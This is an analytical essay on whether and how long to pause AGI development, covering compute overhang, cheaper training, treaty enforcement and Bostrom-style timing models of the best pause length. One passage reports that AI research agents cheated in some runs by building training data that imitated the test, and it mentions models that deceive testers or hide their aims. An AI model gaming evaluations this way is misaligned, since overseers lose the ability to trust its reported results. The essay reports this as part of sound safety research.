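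## How AGI development would differ a century later

If AGI development resumed in 2126, developers would have better chips, probably better methods, and a hundred years of experience with 2026-level AI. They might also have far more competitors. Some of these changes would make AGI easier to control, but others would only make it easier to build.

### Computing power that piles up

Overhang is computing power or methods that build up unused during a pause and allow a sudden jump when it ends. Suppose a treaty limits the size of training runs for twenty years, but engineers keep improving chips. Nora Belrose noted in 2023 that the computing a dollar buys had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same budget would buy 256 times as much after twenty years. If governments then lifted the limit all at once, a company could go straight to a much larger model. Researchers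 would miss the models in between, whose smaller failures might have alerted them to problems, and the public would have no chance to get used to living with those models.

The size of the jump depends on what the ban stops. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) splits the recent growth in AI's effective computing power into three parts. Each year hardware improves about 1.5-fold, spending on it rises 2.5-fold, and better algorithms make the same hardware go three times as far, so the total grows about 11-fold. If spending stopped rising but the rest continued, the total would still grow 4.5-fold a year. If work on algorithms stopped too, hardware alone would give about a 58-fold increase in a decade. (No such rate could last a century, because chips would run into physical limits.)

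In a 2023 exercise by Scott Alexander, severely limiting AI's computing power delayed one forecast of transformative AI only from 2040 to 2070. If the forecasting tool was right, restricting chips alone would not be enough to sustain a pause until 2126, because AI would transform the world 56 years before then even with very few chips.

Jeffrey Heninger doubts that a large overhang would build up. He looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for an externally caused pause followed by rapid catch-up, and reported the results in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* The closest case was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, and engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the pause. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds then rose very fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend.

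He suggests several reasons why such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors leave a banned field quickly, and students choose other careers. A ban on AI would also remove some of the demand that pays for better AI chips. Supporters of nuclear power, for example, hope that lighter regulation would make reactors perhaps ten times cheaper, but they don't expect prices to drop immediately to the level that the 1960s trend would have produced.

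A ban might also slow progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes could account for most of the gains in efficiency between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more as training runs get larger, so a limit on the size of training runs would probably have slowed the measured progress. However, such methods might show little benefit during a pause and then deliver their gains all at once when larger runs resumed.

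Heninger's reply is weaker for a pause that leaves existing AI in use. More than a billion people use AI, and running it takes many chips, so chipmakers would still have customers and a reason to improve their products. To address this, Scher and colleagues would ban research into better chips for AI and let the treaty's governing council cap how many AI chips anyone makes each year. Those rules might keep the overhang fairly small for decades. Without them, a hundred-year pause would probably end with a larger jump than a ten-year one.

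### Many more groups able to build AGI

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) argues that cheaper computing has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given quality. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the biggest spenders can train even better models, so they usually discover new abilities first. Governments then have only a few organisations to supervise, and some time to prepare before a dangerous ability spreads.

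A pause would interfere with the performance effect, because the biggest companies would obey the limit. But it might not stop the access effect, in which case the cost of reaching AGI would keep falling for everyone else. The first group to build it might then be the one most willing to break the law, and nobody would have a more advanced system to defend against it.

Even slow progress would make AGI much cheaper to train after a century. Suppose AGI would cost $10 billion to train today, and the price of computing halves only once every ten years, a quarter of the recent pace. After a hundred years, training AGI would cost about $10 million, which thousands of companies and universities could afford. If the efficiency of algorithms also doubled every ten years, it would cost less than $10,000. Bostrom lists, among the ways a pause could go wrong, that it might last until superintelligence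 can run on consumer hardware, when nobody could govern it.

Falling costs also weaken the pause. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. As algorithms improved, governments would have to keep lowering that limit to give the same protection. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, as they have recently, the limit would fall to a single chip in under three years. The treaty's ban on research into better algorithms would therefore have to work very well for a very long time, and people disagree about whether that would require a police state.

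Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, sorts the changes that make enforcement harder by whether governments could undo them. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate.) Governments could persuade a reluctant state to accept inspections, or start punishing violations again. Collecting chips that have spread around the world would be difficult, and making people forget a better training method or recalling a dangerous model would be almost impossible. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, and the files for the largest open models would fit on a portable hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone, and one successful violation anywhere could end the pause permanently.

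Peter Barnett concludes that governments should act while a handful of factories still make nearly all advanced chips. A pause that began now would start with that advantage and could preserve some of it. He thinks a method for making AI chips without giant factories is unlikely to appear soon, partly because new chip-making processes have taken decades to mature. That is reassuring for a twenty-year pause, but a hundred-year pause would leave plenty of time for such a method to be developed.

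### Alignment research without stronger models

Belrose argued in 2023 that researchers had already tried to work on alignment without advanced AI, and that it went badly. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran experiments on toy systems. She thinks this achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring another "winter" in which nobody could test plausible but false theories.

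Her history is less informative about a pause that begins with the AI of 2026. Researchers would have powerful systems to experiment on, which they lacked before 2020. Even in 2023, a few alignment researchers told Alexander that they still had all the work they could handle with GPT-4.

Existing AI can also do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, inventing facts, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's false belief). For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a model on a single chip, and tried again after seeing the score.

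The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Experienced human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the faults, and on those the agents' best methods beat the best human ideas after about six hours on average. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the 28 researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning method was the best of about 150.

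This work could continue under a strict treaty. One such chip performs at most about 2 × 10^18 operations in half an hour, less than one five-thousandth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would require monitoring. Claude Opus 4.8 already exists, so researchers could keep using it. The main obstacle might be bureaucratic. Belrose expected that safety researchers would need government approval for work that might also make AI more capable, and that this would slow them down a lot.

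The agents succeeded on faults that researchers already knew how to measure. Scoring a model on known kinds of lies is much easier than finding out whether a system smarter than its overseers is hiding its aims. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of their runs, for example by building training data that imitated the test. Chen and colleagues caught and excluded those runs, but cheating would be harder to catch in research with no agreed way to score the answer. Some of Belrose's critics think training a model to behave well may only teach it to play a nicer character. If they are right, a century of such training could make existing AI more pleasant to use without making AGI much safer.

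### Whether the research would run dry

Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest just after AGI becomes possible. In his model, researchers make moderate progress beforehand, because they don't yet know how AGI will work. Once they have the real system to study, they make very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for about another year. After several more years, only slow, fundamental work remains. A century-long pause that began now would end before this rapid progress starts. He often prefers to reach AGI quickly and then wait a little before deploying it.

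These stages are assumptions, and his plan has a drawback that follows from Peter Barnett's argument. Once the system exists, somebody can steal it, copy it or decide to use it, so a pause would be hardest to maintain when researchers were learning the most.

The value of a long wait depends on how quickly researchers run out of new things to learn from existing models. Suppose, for illustration, that research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year at first, and that this rate halves every decade. A 20% risk would fall to about 12% after twenty years, but the next eighty years would only bring it down to just under 10%.

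A longer effort might help with some problems, such as working out how a neural network reaches its decisions. Biologists published a wiring diagram of a roundworm's 302 nerve cells in 1986 and still can't fully predict what the worm will do. As Belrose emphasises, AI researchers have a big advantage because they can read and change every number inside a model and run it again as often as they like. With a century and millions of AI assistants, they might come to understand a 2026 model completely. That would help a lot if AGI worked in a similar way, but much less if somebody built it on different principles.

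Expertise could also disappear. American engineers made a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, until 1989. When the government needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process and most of the people who knew it had left, so relearning it took years. Alignment researchers publish much more of their work, and existing models have learned a lot of it. The skill most at risk is carrying out enormous training runs, since nobody could legally practise it. Losing that skill might help by delaying a reckless group, but it would delay a careful one too. To preserve alignment expertise, governments would have to fund the field for decades while it seemed to have no urgent purpose.

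### Experienced inspectors and different great powers

A century-long treaty would produce several generations of inspectors, which is one of the clearer ways it could make AGI development safer in 2126. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals to watch nuclear sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require a country to admit inspectors to a suspected AI site within 24 hours of the council's request. After decades of such inspections, governments would know what evidence their rivals accept and how to settle a false alarm. They could use the same skills after the pause because, as Peter Barnett points out, slowing or steering AI takes largely the same monitoring as stopping it.

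But the treaty might give power to the wrong countries by then. Its council would begin with the United States and China, each with a veto, and could admit new members only if both agreed. In late 1926 the permanent members of the League of Nations' council were Britain, France, Italy, Japan and Germany, which included neither of today's leading AI powers. The United Nations projected in 2024 that China's population would fall by more than half by 2100, to about 630 million, while India's would stay near 1.5 billion. If India became a leading AI power and still had no vote, it would have much less reason to respect the treaty.

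Nobody can say whether the great powers of 2126 would be wiser or kinder than today's, but having more of them would probably make an agreement on AI harder. Peter Barnett thinks an agreement is easier while two countries lead in AI and can each bring their allies along. With five or six leading powers, there would be more governments to satisfy and more that could cheat.

### Time to make people smarter

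Bostrom describes Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal for human enhancement as a plan for a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help guide the world through the arrival of superintelligence. The appeal is that these people might be able to solve alignment and, because they would still be human, nobody would have to solve it before trusting them. Trusting them would still involve the ordinary difficulty of trusting anyone.

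This use of the time needs decades. If doctors could safely produce such children by 2040, the first would finish their training in the mid-2060s. A thirty-year pause would end before they had done any work, while a hundred-year pause would last through their whole careers and leave time for two more generations.

Enhancing human intelligence might not work. Today, choosing among a couple's embryos would probably add only a few IQ points on average, and larger gains would mean changing many genes at once, which nobody can do safely. Very clever people can also be dishonest or badly mistaken, and those able to solve alignment could also build AGI. Scher and colleagues think that probably only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced AI work today, which makes it feasible to keep track of them. A ban on research would be much harder to enforce in a generation with thousands of times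 as many people of that ability. Enhancement would therefore make AGI safer mainly if governments kept control of AI chips.

### An orderly resumption

Suppose it is 2126 and the treaty still works. Hardware would allow training runs a million times larger than the legal limit. The council members agree that alignment methods have a good enough record to begin raising the limit. They raise it tenfold every two years instead of lifting it all at once, so developers need twelve years to reach the largest run the hardware allows.

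One international project trains the models, in data centres where inspectors already work. (Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored project as one condition for ending the halt they propose, along with strong controls on misuse.) Researchers have two years to study each new model, and any council member can block the next step. If a model deceives its testers, the project stops until somebody understands why.

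Belrose doubts that governments would manage such a careful exit. She also argues that even a gradual one would release computing power faster than it would have grown without a pause. But a tenfold increase every two years is about 3.2-fold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the recent growth in computing for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. Computing power could therefore grow more slowly during an orderly exit than it has recently. Better algorithms developed during the pause would speed up AI progress, so the council might have to take smaller steps.

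### A resumption after the treaty collapses

Suppose the treaty fails in 2096. One great power suspects another of running a secret AGI project, and the inspectors can't rule it out. The first power's leaders face a choice that Scher and colleagues foresee: they can risk a hidden project succeeding, or risk leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They expel the inspectors and switch their data centres from running old models to training new ones. Their rival does the same within weeks.

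Neither side knows how far ahead the other is. Both skip the intermediate models and start the largest training run they can, so any overhang that has built up produces a sudden jump in capabilities. Alignment researchers get two weeks to study the results instead of the two years they asked for. Smaller countries and some companies also try to build AGI, because it has become cheap enough. The winner may be able to lock in its rule if its AI obeys it.

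Leaving existing AI in use makes this collapse more dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if governments scrapped AI chips and the factories that make them, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Their treaty keeps the chips so that people can keep using today's models, but those chips could be used to train new models soon after the inspectors leave.

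### What separates the two

The chips and algorithms could be almost as good in 2096 as in 2126, and the two societies could be equally rich, tolerant and well educated. The main difference is that in the orderly case rivals can still check on each other, so each can go slowly without fearing that the other is racing ahead.

Checking works only if few groups can build AGI. A twelve-year schedule would be useless if any university could train it for $10,000. Alignment researchers also have to be able to tell when a model is unsafe, and governments have to trust their judgment enough to stop. And every country with enough chips to race needs a say in the decision, or it may not wait for the others.

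Governments could guard against a sudden collapse by allowing far fewer chips, but people would then get less use out of existing AI, including for alignment research.

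## How the best length of a pause depends on the trend

The best length for a pause depends mainly on how fast waiting makes AGI safer and how fast other dangers add up in the meantime. A small change in either rate can shift the best length from eighty years to zero.

### A simple timing model

Binder (2021) set out a minimal model of this choice, which Bostrom and others have since extended. Society faces a background risk of h a year for as long as it waits. The transition risk starts at p0 and falls at a rate g, because people use the time to prepare. If society builds AGI after t years, its chance of coming through both dangers is:

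exp(−ht) × (1 − p0 × exp(−gt))

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance of then surviving AGI.

To find the best time to stop, compare what one more year would gain and lose. Call the remaining transition risk p. Another year of preparation cuts it by about g × p. The same year brings a chance h of some other catastrophe, but this costs something only if AGI would have gone well, so the loss is h × (1 − p). Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger. The two are equal when:

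p = h ÷ (g + h)

Society should therefore build AGI once the transition risk falls to that level, or immediately if the risk is already below it.

In one example, the transition risk starts at 20% and falls by 1% of its current level each year. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, the stopping point is about 9%, which society reaches after 79 years. If the background risk is 0.2% a year, the stopping point is about 17%, which society reaches after 18 years. If the background risk is 0.3% a year, the stopping point is 23%, which is above the starting 20%, so waiting doesn't help. The table gives the best wait in years for other rates of progress, still starting from 20%.

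| Yearly fall in transition risk | Background risk 0.1% | Background risk 0.2% | Background risk 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 79 | 18 | 0 |
| 2% | 72 | 39 | 21 |
| 5% | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| 10% | 30 | 23 | 19 |

When the background risk is low, the best pause is longest if progress is fairly slow. Fast progress brings most of the improvement within a few decades, and very slow progress brings too little to justify a long wait.

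The first decades of a long pause provide most of the benefit. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and progress is 1% a year, going ahead at once gives an 80% chance of survival. Waiting 30 years raises this to 82.7%, and waiting the full 79 years raises it to 84%. A mistake about the background risk could easily outweigh this gain. If the risk turned out to be 0.3%, a society that had committed itself to a century-long pause would have only a 69% chance. Someone who thinks 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3% are equally likely, and has to choose a fixed date now, should wait about 19 years.

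The starting risk from AI matters even more. If it is 50% and falls at 1% a year, the best waits are about 170, 110 and 77 years for the three background risks. If it is 5%, the best wait is zero in all three cases. Two people who agree about everything except the starting risk could therefore disagree about the best wait by more than a century.

These figures hold only if preparation keeps removing the same share of the remaining risk each year, which is doubtful over a century. If research removes 5% a year at first, and this rate halves every decade, the best waits starting from a 20% risk are about 26, 18 and 13 years in the three cases. The background risk matters less here, because after two or three decades there is little left to gain from waiting.

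### Dangers that arrive once, or fade

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that another year of alignment research might cut the risk from AI by about 1%, while dangers that accumulate with time, such as natural disasters, add only 0.003% a year. If those were the only other dangers and the risk from AI again started at 20%, the best wait in the timing model would be about 420 years.

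But that essay treats the dangers of other new technologies as step risks, which a society faces when it develops the technology, however long it waits beforehand. According to the essay, these risks together could be as large as the risk from AI, and hurrying towards superintelligence might then make humanity safer, because superintelligence could help it survive them.

Step risks can make the best date for AGI jump by centuries. For example, a dangerous new biological technology might arrive in 2060, with a one-off 10% chance of ending civilisation unless aligned superintelligence already exists. Society would have about an 86% chance of surviving if it built AGI just before 2060, and an 89% chance if it accepted the biological risk and then waited centuries to build AGI. If the biological risk were 15%, waiting would give only an 84% chance, and the best date for AGI would move from the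 2440s to 2059.

Society might also reduce the background risk while it waited. If that risk were 0.2% a year now and halved every 50 years, the total over all future time would be about 13%. In the example with 1% progress, waiting would then always be worthwhile, because the background risk would shrink faster than the transition risk. A world that never built AGI would have an 87% chance of surviving, compared with 80% if it went ahead now. It is optimistic to assume that the background risk keeps halving, but it is also a strong assumption that it never falls. If it never falls, a society without AGI is certain to die out eventually, so in the simple model it is always best to stop waiting at some point, however dangerous AGI still is.

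### When society becomes less ready

If readiness gets worse, g is negative and the transition risk rises every year. Both parts of the formula then shrink over time, so waiting never helps, even with no background risk. A 20% transition risk that grew at 0.5% a year would reach 33% after a century. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of coming through would fall from 80% to 61% over the same period.

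That rules out a pause only if the decline is lasting. Democracy recovered after 1942, and readiness might also fall for a while before improving. Suppose the transition risk grows by 1% a year for 20 years, then falls by 2% a year, with a background risk of 0.1%. A 20-year pause would end just as the transition risk peaked, with a 74% chance of success. A pause would have to last about 39 years to do as well as no pause, and the best length would be about 102 years, with an 86% chance. Relying on this pattern is risky, though, because a society that had become less competent for 20 years would have to keep the pause going until things improved.

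### When the future itself becomes better or worse

In the model so far, every successful transition is equally good. But the society that builds AGI may lock in its values, and a future shaped by the society of 2126 could be better or worse than one shaped by today's.

If the value of a successful outcome grows at a rate v, that growth offsets some of the background risk h, so the stopping rule is the same with h − v in place of h. In the earlier example, the background risk is 0.2% and the best wait is 18 years. The best wait rises to 79 years if success also becomes 0.1% more valuable each year, and falls to zero if it becomes 0.1% less valuable each year. If the value of success grows faster than the background risk, society should keep waiting for as long as that growth continues.

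Values could easily matter more than survival. An 80% chance of survival can rise by at most a quarter, while MacAskill's estimate that a surviving humanity will achieve only 5–10% of what it could leaves room for at least a tenfold improvement. Doubling what a surviving humanity achieves over a century would mean growth of about 0.7% a year, more than any of the background risks in the table. If institutional decay halved it over that century instead, and the background risk were 0.1%, waiting would be worthwhile only if the transition risk fell by more than about 3.2% a year.

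Waiting can help even when readiness declines, if the value of a successful transition is growing. This might happen in a society that became kinder but less competent. If the transition risk started at 20% and grew by a relative 0.5% a year, and the background risk were 0.1% a year, a short wait would still be worthwhile if the value of success grew by more than about 0.23% a year. But nobody knows how to measure that value, and people with different morals wouldn't even agree on whether it was rising.

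### Bostrom's model for people alive today

Bostrom asks in his 2026 paper when launching superintelligence would be best for people who already exist. He first compares launching it now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have an average of 40 years left to live. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them an average of about 1,400 years to live. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

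This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

He then lets people wait while safety improves. The model then resembles the simple one, except that most of the risk that adds up during the wait is ordinary death. An average of 40 remaining years means a death rate of 2.5% a year, about 8 to 25 times the background risks in the table. If safety research cuts the transition risk by 1% a year, the stopping point is about 69%, so someone who put the risk at 20% would launch at once.

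Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. By his formula, the best delay is at most about 3 years if the risk starts at 20%, 10 years if it starts at 50%, and 32 years if it starts at 95%, however fast safety research goes. (If the risk is above 97% and never falls, it is best never to launch.) A century-long pause is therefore very hard to justify by its benefits to people alive today.

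He also varies several assumptions. Caring less about the distant future leads to a somewhat later launch, because the extra centuries of life count for less. Assuming that each additional year of life is worth a little less than the one before also leads to a later launch. This assumption fits the fact that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die immediately. Expecting life to be much better after superintelligence leads to an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the interests of old, ill and poor people also shortens the delay, because they have the most to gain from an early launch.

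In the versions where safety research speeds up once AGI exists, the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. In one scenario where AGI would otherwise arrive in five years, the best time for full deployment can be as early as 1.3 years from now, including the pause. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though he says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

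### Objections to the model, and Bostrom's replies

Many readers objected that the model leaves out future people. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom is alarmed that a philosopher best known for stressing the far future published this analysis first and left the impersonal one for later. He fears that policymakers will take the results literally.

Bostrom replied in discussions of the paper that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a fuller view, and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He had already written several papers from the impersonal perspective. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to weighing everyone who might ever live. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

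Even a modest concern for future people changes the results a lot. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, Bostrom's formula gives a launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. People willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy could wait about 22 years, when the risk would be 16%.

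Another reader pointed out that the simplest version of the model also implies that killing 97% of people would be acceptable if it extended the lives of the other 3%. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, so in the model this is equivalent to a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find that trade horrifying, but for anyone who cares at all about the future, it is still better than a 97% chance of extinction, because the survivors could rebuild.

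Bostrom answered that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, since it ignores things like how benefits are shared. He added that deliberately killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected deaths are equal. The reader replied that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers, such as the 32% above. That seems right, because while Bostrom's distinction gives a reason to treat the two deals differently, it doesn't show that a 32% chance of killing everyone is acceptable.

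In the model, the best wait also depends on how soon people would die without superintelligence. If medicine raised the average remaining lifespan to 400 years, a 20% risk that fell by 1% a year would justify waiting about 34 years, whereas before it justified no wait. Bostrom similarly thinks it might make sense to launch in 50 years if a 90% fall in age-related decline were clearly coming within five years. A critic complained that he carefully models the speed of safety research but never estimates how likely such a medical breakthrough is. Bostrom replied that progress on ageing has been slow so far. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which would be another reason to pause late rather than early.

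Haggstrom also argues that the model leaves out what people want. If people were asked to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand years of life, he suspects most would think the question was mad. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence. Other readers noted that the model treats death as the worst outcome, although a few powerful people might use obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude. If such an outcome were as bad as success is good, each percentage point of risk of it would count as much as two points of extinction risk.

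### What a society could learn while it waits

A government can end a pause later, but nobody can undo the arrival of a superintelligence. Waiting therefore has option value, which is the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose the risk from AGI is either 5% or 35%, with equal odds, and ten more years of research would reveal which. The background risk is 0.2% a year, and preparation cuts the AGI risk by 1% a year in both cases. If society has to fix a date in advance, its best choice is to wait 18 years, which gives it an 80.4% chance of surviving. Committing to a century would lower that to 76%. If society can decide after ten years, it should go ahead at once in the safer case and wait another 64 years in the more dangerous one, which raises its overall chance to 82.7%.

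*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies what a regulator should do when a technology can't be reversed. People learn about the technology by using it more widely, which is risky, and by waiting, which delays the benefits. The developer may know more than the regulator and may bear less of the harm. The paper proves that, in its model, an "adaptive speed limit" gives the best worst-case guarantee. Under this rule, the regulator caps how far the technology can advance in each period and revises the cap as evidence comes in. Any other rule with the same guarantee would give the regulator a reason to abandon it later.

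A fixed century-long halt keeps the speed limit at zero regardless of what evidence emerges over those hundred years, so later governments would often have good reason to drop it. But the model has a single regulator that acts in the public interest and can enforce its limit, and a treaty between rivals has neither of these advantages.

Waiting to learn more is useful only if the evidence is good. In the version of Bostrom's model with safety tests, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its true risk, so one with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes each test 80% of the time. These tests can expose a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. Testing still improves the outcome in his model, as long as the people in charge let the results change their decision.

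Waiting also can't be fully reversed. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and ending the pause later would not help those who died during it.

### Pauses that never end

Bostrom suggests two ways a pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. In the first, leaders keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the danger is immediate and the benefits are still to come, so they delay again. The second can happen even if leaders don't procrastinate. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, waiting another couple of decades will usually suit them. By the time those decades have passed, other healthy, middle-aged people will be in charge, and they will usually prefer to wait too.

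A model that favours a three-year delay today doesn't necessarily favour another three-year delay next year, though one of his readers thought his own model had this flaw. The rule is to launch when the risk falls to a certain level, and a year of safety research brings that level a year closer. The danger is that people will keep changing the rule.

A small chance of a permanent ban makes a pause much harder to justify if AGI is necessary for a good future. Suppose the chance of a successful transition to AGI is 80% now, and a pause has a 10% chance of becoming permanent. If a permanent ban is as bad as extinction, the chance of success after a pause that ends must be at least 89% for the pause to be worth the risk. If a world without AGI is half as good as a successful transition, 83% is enough. If it is just as good, the risk of a permanent ban is no reason to avoid a pause.

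### A century, a short pause or a renewable one

A pause fixed at a century is simple. Nobody could end it early by bribing the testers, and governments would not have to argue every few years about whether AGI was safe yet. It suits someone who thinks that social progress is slow but reliable, that the background risk is very low, and that future governments would judge the evidence badly. It is a poor choice for anyone less sure, because it would continue even if researchers solved alignment in 20 years and end on schedule even if they hadn't solved it.

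A short pause just before deployment carries much less background risk. AI 2040, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a version of this in a scenario called Plan A. The United States and China first let AI advance under a shared capability ceiling, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and spend several years using that AI to work on alignment.

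In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander gives four reasons not to wait much longer than this. The agreement might collapse, as arms-control treaties have. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might secretly reach superintelligence after a little over a decade. Cheaper computing would eventually let almost anyone build dangerous AI. And risks such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics would build up until they outweighed the falling risk from AI. He thinks this last reason allows a slightly longer wait than the others, but still decades rather than centuries. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* raises the first two problems against a complete and permanent pause, and predicts that such a pause would collapse within years or decades.

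Enforcement could set a tighter limit than any of these. In the main example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause stops being worth keeping for both countries after about 19 months. Growing computing power makes cheating quicker, and the monitoring needed to deter it eventually costs more than the pause is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to about 32 months, still short of the five years in Plan A, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. But the example assumes that computing power doubles every six months throughout. A treaty that also froze chip production would remove most of the problem, though it would reduce growth.

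A short pause might also change society a lot. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy in Plan A roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Institutions might change enormously in a decade like that. A society that paused with the AI of 2026 would probably have changed far less by the time it resumed development.

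A renewable pause, like the halt that Scher and colleagues propose, continues until society meets stated conditions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows the advantage over a fixed date. In its main example, a developer must build up enough safety knowledge to cut the danger of its final model 57-fold, which takes at least 17 months even if all its computing power goes to safety research. The developer has 30 months before a rival might overtake it. If safety research is only half as productive as assumed, the developer can't reach the risk target by the deadline, and nobody knows in advance how productive the research will be. Governments can therefore fix either the date or the level of risk, but they can't safely promise both.

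If a pause could end only once AGI was safe enough, and safety research stalled, the pause would last for ever while the background risk kept adding up. In the timing model, if progress slowed to 0.1% a year with a background risk of 0.1%, the stopping point would rise to 50%, because further waiting would achieve little. A well-designed pause would therefore also include a review if safety research stopped making progress, if other dangers rose sharply, or if inspectors could no longer detect cheating in time. The review would not have to end the pause, since it might be better to change the research programme or reduce the other dangers.

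Governments would also have to decide what happens when they disagree. The pause could expire every ten years unless both the United States and China renewed it, which would be better for someone who mainly fears a permanent ban. But if each government were 95% likely to renew each time, the pause would have only about a 40% chance of lasting a century. Someone who mainly fears a rushed launch would do better with a pause that continued until every government agreed to end it. This pause would be more stable but also more likely to become permanent. Even if each government were 80% likely to agree once AGI was safe, the chance that all agreed would be 64% with two governments and only 33% with five.

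A threatened government would want to end the pause too soon. If it saw a 1% chance each year of its own destruction, and preparation cut the transition risk by 1% a year, it would want to end the pause once the transition risk fell to 50%. For humanity, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, it would be best to wait until the transition risk fell to 9%. Ending the pause should therefore require some evidence that outsiders can check, whatever the voting rules.

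### Pausing now or in two years

One contributor to the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* argues for pausing as soon as possible so that AI can become better at philosophy. Many chances to improve the long-run future come early in the transition to AGI, and hardly anyone is working on them yet. During a pause, people could study how philosophical questions get answered, train AI to reason better about ethics, and persuade companies to take the problem seriously. The first human-level AI systems might then be critical moral advisers instead of flattering their users or doing whatever people seemed to want.

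An AI's ability to reason about ethics matters even if alignment turns out to be easy, because an obedient AI that reasoned badly could help a well-meaning government lock in a terrible mistake. In the timing model, better moral advice would raise the value of success rather than the chance of survival, and the value of success has more room to improve.

Someone in the thread replied that a pause might do about ten times as much good if it came when AI was capable enough to help with this work. Given a choice between an international pause now and one in two years, they would choose the later one. They called all this very tentative, and added that arguing about exact timing might make any pause less likely and that a world about to pause now would be better than the actual one.

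If a later pause would be ten times as useful, it is the better choice unless waiting for it cuts the chance of a pause by more than 90%. But a two-year wait, until December 2028, might be too long. Under the AI Futures Project's November forecast, AGI might already exist by then, and stopping would be hardest to enforce.

Pausing too early could also do harm. Bostrom warns that people might decide the pause had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help more. That worry was stronger in 2023, because AI can now do useful safety research. It might also help with philosophy, although progress there is much harder to measure than progress on fixing a known fault in a model.

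Governments could prepare for a pause before they agree on when to start it. MacAskill wrote in a discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it would be "extremely valuable to have the option to slow down AI development" in future. Locating chips, testing inspection methods and agreeing on what would trigger a pause would be useful whether the pause began next month or in two years. These preparations take time, so a government that wants to be able to pause in 2028 has to start now.
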